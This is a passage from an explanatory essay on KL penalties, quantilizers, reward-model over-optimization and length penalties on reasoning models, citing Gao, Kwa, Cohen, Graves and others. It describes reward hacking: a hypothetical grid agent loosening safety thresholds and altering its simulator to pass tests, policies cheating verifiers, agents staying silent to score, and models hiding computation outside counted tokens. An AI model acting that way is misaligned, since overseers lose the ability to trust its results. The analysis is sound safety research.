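| Chi-squared divergence (average ratio under π, minus 1) | 9 | 0.3% |
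| KL divergence (average log ratio under π) | 2.30 nats | 20% |
| Total variation (share of probability moved) | 0.9 | 90% |

Total variation is the worst of these for safety. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that under a limit on total variation, only the actions with the highest expected reward gain probability. This is bad when the reward is wrong about those actions.

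Chi-squared divergence is a compromise. It averages the ratio without taking the logarithm, so a very large ratio counts for much more than it does in KL divergence. The guarantee by Tang and colleagues described earlier multiplies the reward model's error by the square root of one plus the chi-squared divergence. For the quantilizer with q = 0.1, that factor is about 3.2.

The evidence from training is thin. In 2025, Huang and other researchers proposed a chi-squared penalty for methods that learn directly from preference pairs. They reported that it kept performance steady over several passes through the data, while DPO collapsed after one. Çağatan and Akgün could not reproduce those results in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025).

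Another proposal is to penalize changes in how often an agent visits each situation, instead of changes in its actions. When an agent acts over many steps, a small change in its actions can lead to a large change in where it ends up. A driver who takes one wrong turn at the start of a journey can follow the usual rules afterwards but pass through different places all day. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, report that Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan found KL penalties on actions can be ineffective for this reason, and proposed penalizing changes in visits instead. Kwa and colleagues add that KL divergence has the same weakness with rare, high-reward cases when it is applied to situations.

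### What happens to the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimization directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they treated the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. They then optimized language models against the proxies, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and tracked both the proxy score and the true reward.

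The true reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fit the curves:

best-of-n: R = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b ln d).

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = a/2b and falls to zero at d = a/b, so if the true reward peaks at a KL divergence of 2 nats, the gain is gone by 8 nats. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula on searches of up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods. It measured quality by win rates, with GPT-4 as the judge.

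Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with several KL coefficients. At a given divergence, a larger penalty gave a higher proxy reward but no higher true reward. The penalty affected only how far the policy moved before it settled, so they compare it to stopping the run early. Because the penalty widened the gap between the two rewards, they set it to zero in all their other experiments. They warn that their results with the penalty may depend heavily on the training settings.

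A developer can still use the penalty to stop a policy near the peak, but the penalty does not steer the policy towards outputs that are truly better. A quantilizer's cap, by contrast, would change which outputs gain probability, but Gao and colleagues did not test one.

Their results also show that KL divergence is a poor measure of how hard a system has optimized. For the same improvement, reinforcement learning moved much further from the reference than best-of-n did. A policy can add divergence without optimizing by changing its wording in ways that don't affect the reward. A small, well-aimed change can also transform its behaviour while adding little divergence.

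When a tilted policy starts to move away from its reference, its average true reward changes by the covariance between the proxy and the true reward under the reference, per unit of 1/β. Average true reward therefore rises at first if the proxy tends to be higher when the true reward is higher. The later fall depends on outputs that are rare under the reference and contribute almost nothing to that covariance.

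Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a general argument about this pattern in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes. Under their conditions, an untrained agent is useless but harmless. For example, a humanoid robot with random controls falls over and stays there. A capable agent with a flawed proxy does far worse than the untrained agent unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about what the designers want.

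One example is a coding agent that runs an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. The designers could forbid this trick, but they can't list every trick in advance.

Marklund and colleagues then add a KL penalty towards the best policies available without any knowledge of the environment. They prove that for any limit on the information in the proxy, however small, some proxy within the limit and some strength of penalty together beat the untrained baseline. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, assumes only that some of the baseline policies turn out better than others. It shows that a suitable penalty exists but not how to find one, and in the example with the harmful output the suitable penalty yielded almost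 no improvement.

### Tails of the reward error

Whether an output like the one with a reward of 50 exists depends on how reward errors are distributed. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Financial returns are an example.

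Suppose that under the reference policy, the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³. A second policy copies the reference but raises the chance of a reward above one million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵. Its average reward is at least 10 points higher, and its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.0003 nats. If the policy instead raises the chance of exceeding a higher threshold t to 10/t, the gain is at least as large, and the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. If the reference's chance of exceeding x were e^(−x), the same change would produce a divergence of about 10 nats at any high threshold.

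Kwa and colleagues prove in general that when the proxy is heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy earns hardly more true reward than the reference, because the two policies hardly differ. With a heavy-tailed proxy, Z in the earlier formula is infinite at every β, so the penalized objective has no maximum.

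Light tails are much safer if the error is also independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward then grows without limit as β falls, provided it has no upper bound. With normal distributions, a fixed share of every gain in the proxy is a gain in true reward, and that share is one half if the error and the true reward have equal variance.

Independence is the weak assumption. Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall, which cannot happen in this model. Kwa and colleagues suspect that pushing for high error also brings in features of the text that are bad in themselves. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of true reward but is nonzero only for responses of middling quality. Hard selection on the proxy then picks almost only middling responses with large errors.

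To see which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models.

- A 1.4-billion-parameter model, built on Pythia, scored 30,000 strings of random tokens. The scores looked roughly normal, so light-tailed.
- Starling, with 7 billion parameters, scored 16,000 texts that a chat model had written. These scores also looked light-tailed, although its scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

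Sampling can miss extremely rare outputs, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token strings that Starling overrates. The best string they found was very unlikely under the chat model. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward and be 13.35 nats from the reference. The search found nothing close to the reward of 50. They still conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works. With light tails, the penalty can guard against errors that are independent of the true reward, but real errors probably aren't independent of it. They also did not search every possible string, and future rewards may have heavier tails.

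A reward with an upper limit can't be heavy-tailed in this sense, and the checking programs used for reasoning models give a reward of 1 or 0. But a model can still fool these programs. Suppose the reference can't solve a problem but fools the checker once in a million attempts. At β = 0.05, tilting multiplies the odds of cheating by 485 million, so the optimal policy cheats 99.8% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would cheat at most once in 100,000 attempts. If the reference could also solve the problem honestly once in a thousand attempts, the tilted policy would cheat only about 0.1% of the time, because honest and cheating answers get the same reward.

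### How good is the reference?

Every guarantee so far is relative to the reference, which for a language model is a prediction of what people write. Cohen and colleagues argue that such a prediction can be a poor safeguard even when the people it imitates are trustworthy. In a new situation, a careful predictor must assign some probability to behaviour absent from its training data, because the data can't rule that behaviour out. An optimizer can then seek it out.

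Their proof considers an ideal imitator that weighs every possible computer program as an explanation of the demonstrator, and gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose it gives weight w to the hypothesis that the demonstrator will switch to a policy π after some event that has never happened before. The imitator's probability for any later sequence of actions is then at least w times the probability under π, so the KL divergence of π from the imitator is at most ln(1/w). A hypothesis that takes 20 extra bits to describe has a weight of about one in a million, which limits the total divergence to about 13.9 nats, however long the optimizer follows π.

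A reward-seeking policy can be short to describe, because a program can specify "search for the actions with the highest reward" without listing them. More training data barely helps, because it only makes unprecedented events more complicated to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

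They tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, the unmodified model played the student, and the agent got more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. A constant penalty worked badly because any penalty weak enough to let the agent learn was too weak to matter once the agent had found a high-scoring strategy. They therefore designed the network to keep to a fixed KL budget over the whole conversation.

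With a budget of 20 nats, the agents learned to say nothing, because a silent student counted as neutral and earned them 0.5 per reply. They also used less space between turns to fit in more replies. They used much of their budget on the first few silences, after which the base model predicted more silence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original model to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to a 10-nat agent 85%.

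With a budget of 10 nats, the agent can always do something that the reference does about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers answer a worried student with repeated silence even that often, so the agent was probably further from people than from the model that imitates them. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of empty replies, even though the divergence per token was lower. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, because silence is simple for reasons other than being optimal, and Mixtral is far from the ideal imitator in the proof.

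To fix this, they propose a different reference. A pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible predictions of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability found in any of them. If the correct prediction is in the set, this reference never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. A KL limit relative to it is then at least as strict as one relative to the demonstrator. The reference's probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to build such a reference at scale.

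An entropy bonus has the weakest reference of all, the uniform policy, which picks tokens at random. Çağatan and Akgün replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, scaled by summary length, when training models to summarize Reddit posts.

With a 1-billion-parameter model, training at a normal learning rate over-optimized at every strength of the entropy bonus. At a tenth of that rate, GPT-4o-mini preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones about half the time, up from 30–35% before reinforcement learning, but a run without the bonus did equally well. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, every run with the bonus ended up worse than the starting model, even at a twentieth of the learning rate that worked well with a KL penalty. Entropy tended to rise in the runs that failed, so the bonus was rewarding the drift it was supposed to prevent.

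The KL penalty did not reliably prevent over-optimization in these tests either. Small changes in its coefficient could turn a good run into an over-optimized one, and the right value differed between models trained on the same data. The two model sizes trained with an entropy bonus also ended at almost the same divergence from their reference, but only the larger one collapsed.

### When the reference moves

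As the earlier calculation showed, a penalty does not limit the total change if developers train in stages and use the model from the end of each stage as the reference for the next. In the example of the harmful output with a reward of 50, setting β to about 22 makes that output ten times likelier after one stage. With a moving reference, the policy gives the output 9% of the time after five stages, about half the time after six, and 91% of the time after seven, although no single stage moves the policy more than 0.6 nats.

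Quantilizers have the same weakness, since three stages with q = 0.1 can make an output 1,000 times more likely. The remedy is to set one limit relative to the original reference and divide it among the stages. For instance, two stages with q = 0.32 each keep the total ratio to about ten.

Some moving references still help in practice. In runs by Gao and colleagues, PPO's limit on each update slowed the drift from the starting model and seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty, though they could not explain why.

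### Mildness without a cost of thinking

The quantilizer's guarantee requires only a cap on probability ratios, so an agent can be mild whether or not its computation is limited. In the terms of Hubinger and colleagues, a quantilizer is exactly the reference distribution conditioned on scoring in the top fraction q. They point out that we can condition a model only on what its data can show. For example, a camera would show a diamond in its vault if the diamond were still there, but also if a thief had put a screen displaying the diamond in front of the lens. A high score is ambiguous in the same way, and no limit on computation removes that ambiguity.

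Some agents are mild because their computation really is limited. With best-of-n, the chance that an output appears among the n draws is at most n times its reference probability, so a system limited to ten draws has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. It gets less reward, 0.75 against 1.1 in the three-response example. Rejection sampling would need about 200,000 draws per answer to follow a policy that gives the one-in-a-million output 20% of the time. An agent limited to ten draws could not follow that policy, but a KL limit of 2.30 nats allows it, and a trained network can follow it in a single attempt.

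Policy size had little effect in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but the gap between its proxy and true scores was about the same, and its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Larger reward models, by contrast, gave clearly better true rewards. Marklund and colleagues describe a KL penalty as a constraint on the agent's capabilities, but the agent in their theorem knows its environment perfectly and computes its optimum exactly, and the penalty restricts only how far it acts on that knowledge.

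Reading β as a price on computation would give a developer bad safety advice, because it implies that β should fall as chips get cheaper. Each halving of β squares the factor by which tilting multiplies the harmful output's weight. If β starts at about 22, where that factor is ten, three halvings raise the factor to 100 million. The policy then goes from producing the harmful output once in 100,000 times to producing it 99% of the time, although neither the reward model nor the reference has become more trustworthy.

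## What does a training penalty on computation itself look like?

To make a network compute less, a developer can penalize the computation it uses. The training program multiplies the number of steps, layers or tokens the network used by a coefficient and subtracts the result from the reward. This works only if the amount of computation can vary from problem to problem. An ordinary forward pass always uses the same amount, so researchers first had to build networks that can stop early.

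### Charging for steps

Recurrent neural networks normally apply the same layer once to each item in a sequence. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) lets them apply it several times before moving on. At every step, an extra output called the halting unit produces a number between 0 and 1, and the network stops once these numbers add up to at least 0.99. If the first three are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, it stops after N = 3 steps. Its output is an average over the steps, weighted by the halting values, except that the last step gets only the remainder R that brings the total to 1. In this example, R = 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6.

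The ponder cost is N + R, or 3.6 in this example. Training minimizes

prediction error + τ × ponder cost,

where the time penalty τ is the price of a step. The count N changes only in whole steps, so training has no slope to follow. Graves therefore treats N as fixed and lets training reduce R, which raises the earlier halting values. When the first two add up to 0.99, the third step disappears.

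Graves tested the method on deciding whether an input of 64 numbers contains an odd number of ones. Without extra steps, the network was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With extra steps and a τ of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%, and in the successful networks the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the difficulty. On a task with chains of logical operations, a high τ reduced the networks to one step, and they did no better than ordinary networks. On sorting, the best networks cut the error from about 12% to 6% but needed about nine times as much computation.

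Graves tried values of τ from 0.0001 to 1 rather than deriving one from a machine, and found that the networks' behaviour was quite sensitive to the choice. Graves suggests that a more principled choice would be possible if errors and computation had a common measure, such as money.

Graves also tried treating each halting value as the probability of stopping at that step and penalizing the expected number of steps. The networks learned to avoid most of this penalty by setting the first halting value just below the threshold, keeping the next ones at zero, and stopping several steps later. With a first value of 0.98 and a stop at step 10, the expected number of steps is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18, so the network would run ten steps but be penalized for about one. The last step had little weight in the average, so the networks made its values much larger to compensate.

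### A KL penalty that does price computation

That trick gains nothing in the later *PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021), because its network actually stops at random. At each step the network has some probability of stopping, and if it stops, it answers with that step's prediction. A first value of 0.98 now means that the network stops after one step 98% of the time.

Let p be the resulting probability distribution over the number of steps n. Training minimizes the expected prediction error plus β KL(p‖G), where the reference G is a geometric distribution, which has the same chance g of stopping at every step and so averages 1/g steps. The probability of stopping at step n under G is g(1 − g)ⁿ⁻¹. Putting this into the definition of the KL divergence, and ignoring the maximum number of steps, gives

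KL(p‖G) = ln(1/g) + (E[n] − 1) ln[1/(1 − g)] − H(p).

The term with E[n] adds a fixed penalty for every step after the first. H(p) is an entropy bonus for varying the number of steps, and ln(1/g) is a constant. The penalty per step is 0.105 nats when g = 0.1 and 2.30 nats when g = 0.9.

This KL penalty discourages computation because p and G are distributions over amounts of computation, and G makes each extra step less likely than the last by the same factor. The logarithm turns that factor into a constant penalty per step. If G made every number of steps equally likely, only the entropy bonus would remain. By contrast, the KL penalty in RLHF compares distributions over texts, and the reference does not make a text less likely by a fixed factor for each extra token.

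An entropy bonus on a language model's tokens can even reward more computation. The entropy of a whole response is the sum of the average entropies of its successive tokens, so a bonus summed over the response grows with its length. At a temperature of 0.001 and an entropy of 0.3 nats per token, 1,000 more tokens add 0.3 points to the bonus.

Banino and colleagues say that they want the network to explore different amounts of computation, rather than explicitly minimizing the number of steps. They expect it to use computation efficiently as a form of Occam's razor. They also see the shared units of the KL divergence and the prediction error as an advantage over Graves's method. The KL term still needs a weight, β, which they set to 0.01, so a nat of KL divergence counted for a hundredth of a nat of error. With g = 0.1, an extra step added only about 0.001 nats to the loss.

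On the odd-or-even task, PonderNet was more accurate than Graves's method with less computation. With a reference that averaged ten steps, PonderNet settled at about three. It failed only with g = 0.9, where the reference averages about one step. The penalty can't explain that failure, since two extra steps would have added 0.046 nats to the loss, while solving the task would have reduced it by up to 0.69. The network probably failed because this reference gives the third step a probability of only 0.009, which left it little training on longer computations.

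It is still hard to train a network to decide when to stop computing. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) compared ways of choosing how many times a network repeats its layers when adding binary numbers. Networks trained in the style of PonderNet were less accurate on unfamiliar inputs than those trained with a method based on reinforcement learning, and they often ended up stopping at the same step nearly every time.

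The same penalty can be applied to layers. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016) applied Graves's ponder cost to an image-recognition network, counting the layer units it evaluated. Early-exit networks end the forward pass when the layers so far have probably found the right answer. In *Learning to Ponder* (2025), a small controller takes a language model's internal state as input and either refines it again or stops.

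### Charging for tokens

A language model that reasons in writing already has a variable workload, because every token takes another forward pass. Developers can therefore leave the network as it is and put a price on length. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, did this for a model from Moonshot AI. Their objective includes both a KL penalty, with the latest policy as its reference, and a separate reward for short responses. For each problem the model writes several responses, and a correct one receives a length reward of

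0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest),

multiplied by a weight. A wrong response gets the same amount if it is negative and zero otherwise.

Three correct responses of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens would receive 0.5, 0 and −0.5 before weighting. So would three of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 tokens, although the second group takes ten times the computation. The penalty for each extra token therefore depends on how much the responses to that problem vary in length. Du and colleagues found that the penalty could slow early training, so they switched it on later. In a separate stage they trained a version for short reasoning, which scored 60.8% on AIME 2024, a maths competition, using an average of 3,272 tokens. Their full-length version scored 77.5%.

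Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, also measure length relative to other answers. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a correct one earns

1 − α σ(z),

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the answer is longer than the average correct answer to the same prompt, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. With α = 0.1, a correct answer of average length earns 0.95, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.927. A correct answer always beats a wrong one, however long it is.

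Training ran for only 100 steps, on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. For the larger model, α = 0.1 cut the average answer on a standard set of maths problems from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by one percentage point. On AIME, α = 0.2 cut the average from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and accuracy fell by two points. The model learned to shorten its answers more on easier problems. Compared with training at α = 0, training at α = 0.2 reduced token use by 77% on grade-school problems and 22% on AIME.

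Arora and Zanette also used a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001 set separately from α. The two terms can conflict. A policy that always solves a problem in a few tokens computes less, but the KL penalty discourages it if the reference rarely solves the problem in so few tokens.

The weight α can also stop having any effect. GRPO scores each response by how many standard deviations its reward is above the group's average. Arora and Zanette consider a prompt that the model always gets right, with rewards spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The shortest response is then √3 (about 1.7) standard deviations above the average whatever α is, so a weight of 0.01 would push towards short answers as hard as one of 0.4. When they tried this scoring, length and accuracy both fell sharply, so they left it out.

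Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, set a target instead. They add an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each prompt, and the reward is

(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |target − length|.

This isn't quite a price on computation, because it also charges for thinking too little. A model that solves an easy problem in 500 tokens when the prompt asks for 3,600 loses 0.93 of its 1 point. A second stage of training removes this fault with the reward

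(1 if correct, otherwise 0) × clip(0.0003 × (target − length) + 0.5, 0, 1).

Here a correct answer of exactly the target length earns 0.5, and one at least 1,667 tokens shorter earns the full point.

They started from DeepScaleR, the same small reasoning model that Zhu and colleagues used. After training, the average length of its answers was within about 3% of the target on maths problems but off by 20–40% on unfamiliar subjects. The model trained on exact targets scored about one point below a comparable model without length control, while the one trained on maximum lengths matched that model. Each doubling of the length budget raised accuracy by about the same amount.

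Papers penalize length in different ways. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* uses the discount factor γ from the Bellman equation as a small penalty on each token. If γ is 0.9999, a correct answer keeps 90% of its value after 1,000 tokens and 37% after 10,000. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* uses a reward that changes in steps around a target length. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) cut off responses that are too long. They shortened outputs by over 70% and beat the accuracy of earlier methods, and they attribute the accuracy losses in earlier work to poorly tuned reinforcement learning.

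### When to stop thinking

Suppose a model has probability p(ℓ) of solving a problem after ℓ tokens of reasoning. A correct answer earns 1 point and each token costs c. The best length maximizes

p(ℓ) − cℓ.

Another token is worth writing if it raises the chance of success by more than c. With diminishing returns, the model should stop at the length where the slope p′(ℓ) falls to c.

Suppose an easy problem has p(ℓ) = 1 − exp(−ℓ/500) and a hard one has p(ℓ) = 0.8 × [1 − exp(−ℓ/8,000)], so the model can never solve the hard one more than 80% of the time. The slopes are 0.002 × exp(−ℓ/500) and 0.0001 × exp(−ℓ/8,000). Setting each slope equal to c gives ℓ = 500 ln(0.002/c) for the easy problem and ℓ = 8,000 ln(0.0001/c) for the hard one.

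| Price per 1,000 tokens | Easy problem: tokens | Easy problem: accuracy | Hard problem: tokens | Hard problem: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 2,190 | 99% | 11,090 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 1,840 | 97.5% | 5,550 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 1,500 | 95% | 0 | 0% |

Each doubling of the penalty cuts about 350 tokens from the easy problem and about 5,500 from the hard one. At a penalty of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, the first token on the hard problem adds no more expected reward than the penalty subtracts, so the model should not attempt it. A penalty that looks harmless on easy problems can therefore stop the model from attempting hard ones.

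The design of the penalty can prevent this. If the total penalty is capped at 0.3 points, tokens after the first 3,000 add nothing to it. The model's best choice on the hard problem is then to think for as long as it can, for a reward of nearly 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. On the easy problem, its best choice is still to stop at 1,500 tokens, for a reward of 0.80 compared with 0.70 for thinking indefinitely. Penalizing length only when the answer is correct, as Arora and Zanette do, also helps. If the reward at the highest penalty rate is p(ℓ) × (1 − cℓ), the best length for the hard problem is about 4,300 tokens instead of zero, and the accuracy is 33%.

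The rule about slopes fails when progress comes all at once. Suppose a proof takes 6,000 tokens to set up, and the model has no chance of success before then and a 90% chance afterwards. With a penalty of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, the total penalty is 0.6 and the attempt is worthwhile, even though almost none of the tokens raises the chance of success. With a penalty of 0.2 per 1,000 tokens, the total is 1.2, so the model should not start. But if it has already written half, the remaining penalty is only 0.6, so it should finish.

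### Effort settings

Developers now let users choose how much a model thinks. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes how it trained this into an open model with 552 billion parameters. Each prompt in training states an effort level b between 1 and 100, and the program subtracts a length penalty of

min{C, k(b) × (reasoning tokens / L)},

where L is a reference length and C is the largest possible deduction. The price falls exponentially as the effort rises:

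k(b) = k₀ exp(−(b − b_min)/d).

Here b_min is the lowest effort level used in training, k₀ is the penalty coefficient at that level, and d sets how fast the coefficient falls as effort rises. The program compares responses only with others at the same effort level, so long responses at high effort are not judged against short ones at low effort.

DeepSeek justifies the exponential with the stopping rule above. If the benefit of thinking decays exponentially, each increase of d in effort divides the penalty per token by 2.7 and should add a fixed number of tokens for a given problem. In the example, it adds 500 tokens for the easy problem and 8,000 for the hard one, as long as the model has a reason to think at all. DeepSeek presents this as an approximation, since the effort instruction can change how the model reasons.

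The public service offers three settings, "low", "high" and "max", which set b to 50, 75 and 100. DeepSeek tested efforts from 25 to 100 on eight sets of maths, science, knowledge and programming problems. Average response length grew by a factor of 2.0 to 3.1, and accuracy did not fall on any set. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard maths problems, the average response grew from 29,100 tokens to 86,100 and accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, accuracy rose by only 1.3 points.

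The effort setting gave rougher control when the model worked as an agent on programming tasks. Higher effort always produced longer runs, but the success rate sometimes levelled off or dipped at intermediate settings. DeepSeek also found that when the model could already do most of the tasks, the software connecting it to its tools mattered at least as much as the effort setting.

Other developers have published similar training methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes combining an effort setting with a penalty proportional to length. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a Korean model trained on the two L1 rewards, with about 300 steps on exact lengths followed by about 100 on maximum lengths. The token budgets were 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384.

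### What sets the price?

Unlike the KL penalty in RLHF, these penalties count something that really takes computation. The price attached to each token is another matter.

DeepSeek's penalty per token is different at every effort level, although the weights and chips are the same, so it can't be a measure of what a token costs the company. It makes more sense as a measure of how much the user values a correct answer, since doubling that value has the same effect on the best length as halving the penalty. DeepSeek chose the constants to shape the product, using k₀ to adjust the general pressure towards short reasoning and d to adjust how differently the model behaves at each effort level.

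A token penalty implies a monetary value for a correct answer. The reward in *L1* subtracts 0.0003 points for every token beyond the target, so 3,333 extra tokens cancel a correct answer. If tokens cost $1 per million to produce, this values a correct answer at a third of a cent. Aggarwal and Welleck probably did not intend that valuation, since they did not tune the penalty weight much and wanted lengths to match a target. On MathArena Apex, DeepSeek's highest effort setting used an extra 57,000 tokens per problem, or about 6 cents at the same price, and gained 40 percentage points of accuracy. The extra tokens pay off if a correct answer is worth more than 14 cents.

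A token isn't a fixed amount of computation either. Standard attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so later tokens take more computation. Arora and Zanette point out that the computation for attention grows with the square of the sequence length. A flat penalty per token is therefore too small for long responses. DeepSeek redesigned its attention so that a context 256 times longer raises the arithmetic per token by only a quarter, which makes a flat penalty much more accurate for its model. Tokens from different models also differ. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) ranks models by accuracy per token and by accuracy per dollar, and the two rankings differ. Gemini 3.1 Pro, limited to 8,000 tokens, has higher accuracy per token than small models, but models with 4 billion parameters are far cheaper to run.

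Some length penalties have little to do with computation. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) uses one to stop a model from exploiting its reward. Without the penalty, the model's final answers grew rapidly while its reasoning stayed about the same length, apparently because long answers scored well. Reasoning and answers grew together at a moderate rate when the penalty was added. Its purpose is closer to that of InstructGPT's KL penalty than to that of Graves's time penalty.

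Real shortages of computation usually affect training through a hard limit rather than a penalty. Aggarwal and Welleck trained with at most 4,000 tokens per response because they lacked the computing power for more, although the developers of their starting model had used 24,000. This also limited the response length they could set as a target, and they expect that training with longer contexts would let their model match or beat the starting model. With faster chips they would probably have raised the limit, as we should expect if it reflected a real shortage.

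A training system can also favour short responses without anyone intending it. DeepSeek's system generated many responses at once, and the short ones finished first, so they dominated the first training batches. DeepSeek had to discard some of them to keep the model from overfitting to very short answers.

### What the penalties break

The penalty should do the most damage on hard problems, as the worked example suggests. Arora and Zanette's results fit this only partly. Their method protects hard problems by comparing each answer with others to the same prompt, and the AIME score fell only about two points at α = 0.2. But their strongest setting, α = 0.4, lowered accuracy more than the others. They think the responses shrank too quickly for the model to adapt. Kimi's short version lost about 17 points on AIME, but its developers trained it for a much smaller budget.

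In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), too large a penalty could reduce the reward for a long, correct answer almost to zero, leaving the model little reason to prefer it to a wrong one. The paper also reports that the model sometimes answered without reasoning first. This did little harm on grade-school maths, where a 7-billion-parameter model could lose 90% of its reasoning and still get the answer right. Training on problems this easy can therefore hide the harm a penalty would do on harder ones.

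Researchers have added safeguards to these penalties. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method that limits the reward for shortening, to prevent "length collapse" early in training, and another that adjusts the penalty during training according to the model's accuracy. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) penalizes parts of the reasoning differently depending on what each part does. It also describes earlier methods that adjust the penalty to how often the model solves each problem, or that reward useful reflection so that training does not remove it.

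The reasoning may become harder to follow even when the answers are just as accurate. A reward for correct, short responses gives no credit for being easy to follow, so a model can gain by dropping explanations that a human reader needs but it does not. In a harmless example from Arora and Zanette, the original model wrote more than a page when asked for 1 + 1, and the trained one answered within a few tokens. On a hard problem, the missing steps might be the ones a person would need to check the answer. Arora and Zanette report accuracy and length, which would not show whether those steps were lost.

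A penalty can also miss computation that the model does elsewhere. DeepSeek counts only reasoning tokens, so a model could reduce its penalty by working through the problem in its final answer instead. Graves found a similar trick in 2016, in networks that ran many steps but were penalized for about one.

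## Can information-cost models forecast how capable AI systems spend computation?

A developer who penalizes token use still has to train the model to find out what the penalty does. An information-cost model could in principle save some of that work. Given the rewards, a default behavior and a penalty per nat, it should predict which mistakes a system makes and how long the system takes to answer. Psychologists have tested such predictions on people with some success. Since 2025, researchers have also measured how language models use tokens, so we can ask whether the same predictions hold for them.

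### What the models predict

In policy compression, the reference is the agent's own average behaviour. At a price of β per nat of information, the agent's best policy follows the tilted formula:

π*(a|s) ∝ p(a) exp(r(s,a)/β),

where p(a) is how often it takes action a across all situations. (Psychologists usually write β for the inverse of this price.)

Under this formula, mistakes become exponentially rarer as they lose more reward, a pattern that psychologists call softmax choice. An agent with a high β defaults to the action it takes most often. Each additional nat of information increases reward by less than the one before. Predicting response time requires another assumption, that the agent reads its policy out of memory at a constant number of bits per second. Its response time should then rise linearly with the information it uses.

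In a task from *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making* (Liu, Gershman and Bari, 2025), a person sees one of four pictures and presses one of four keys. The right key is rewarded 75% of the time and any other key 25%. Guessing uses no information and gives an average reward of 0.375 per trial. Pressing the right key half the time takes 0.21 bits and raises the average to 0.5. Always pressing it takes 2 bits and raises the average to 0.75. The first 0.21 bits therefore add half as much reward as the remaining 1.79 bits.

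Suppose a key press takes 0.4 seconds and each bit adds 0.3 seconds. With no pause between trials, the policy that earns the most per second presses the right key on only about half of trials. With a two-second pause, it presses the right key on about 97% of trials, because hurrying saves only a small share of the total time per trial.

### The record in people

In 2020 Samuel Gershman used the theory to explain perseveration, the tendency to repeat an action after it has stopped being the best one. He used data from 91 people learning which key went with which picture and from 1,000 players of an online task-switching game. The reward that the theory predicted from each person's policy complexity correlated with their actual reward at 0.91 and 0.96 in the two datasets. These correlations slightly overstate the support for the theory, because people who press the right keys more often have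 both higher predicted reward and higher actual reward.

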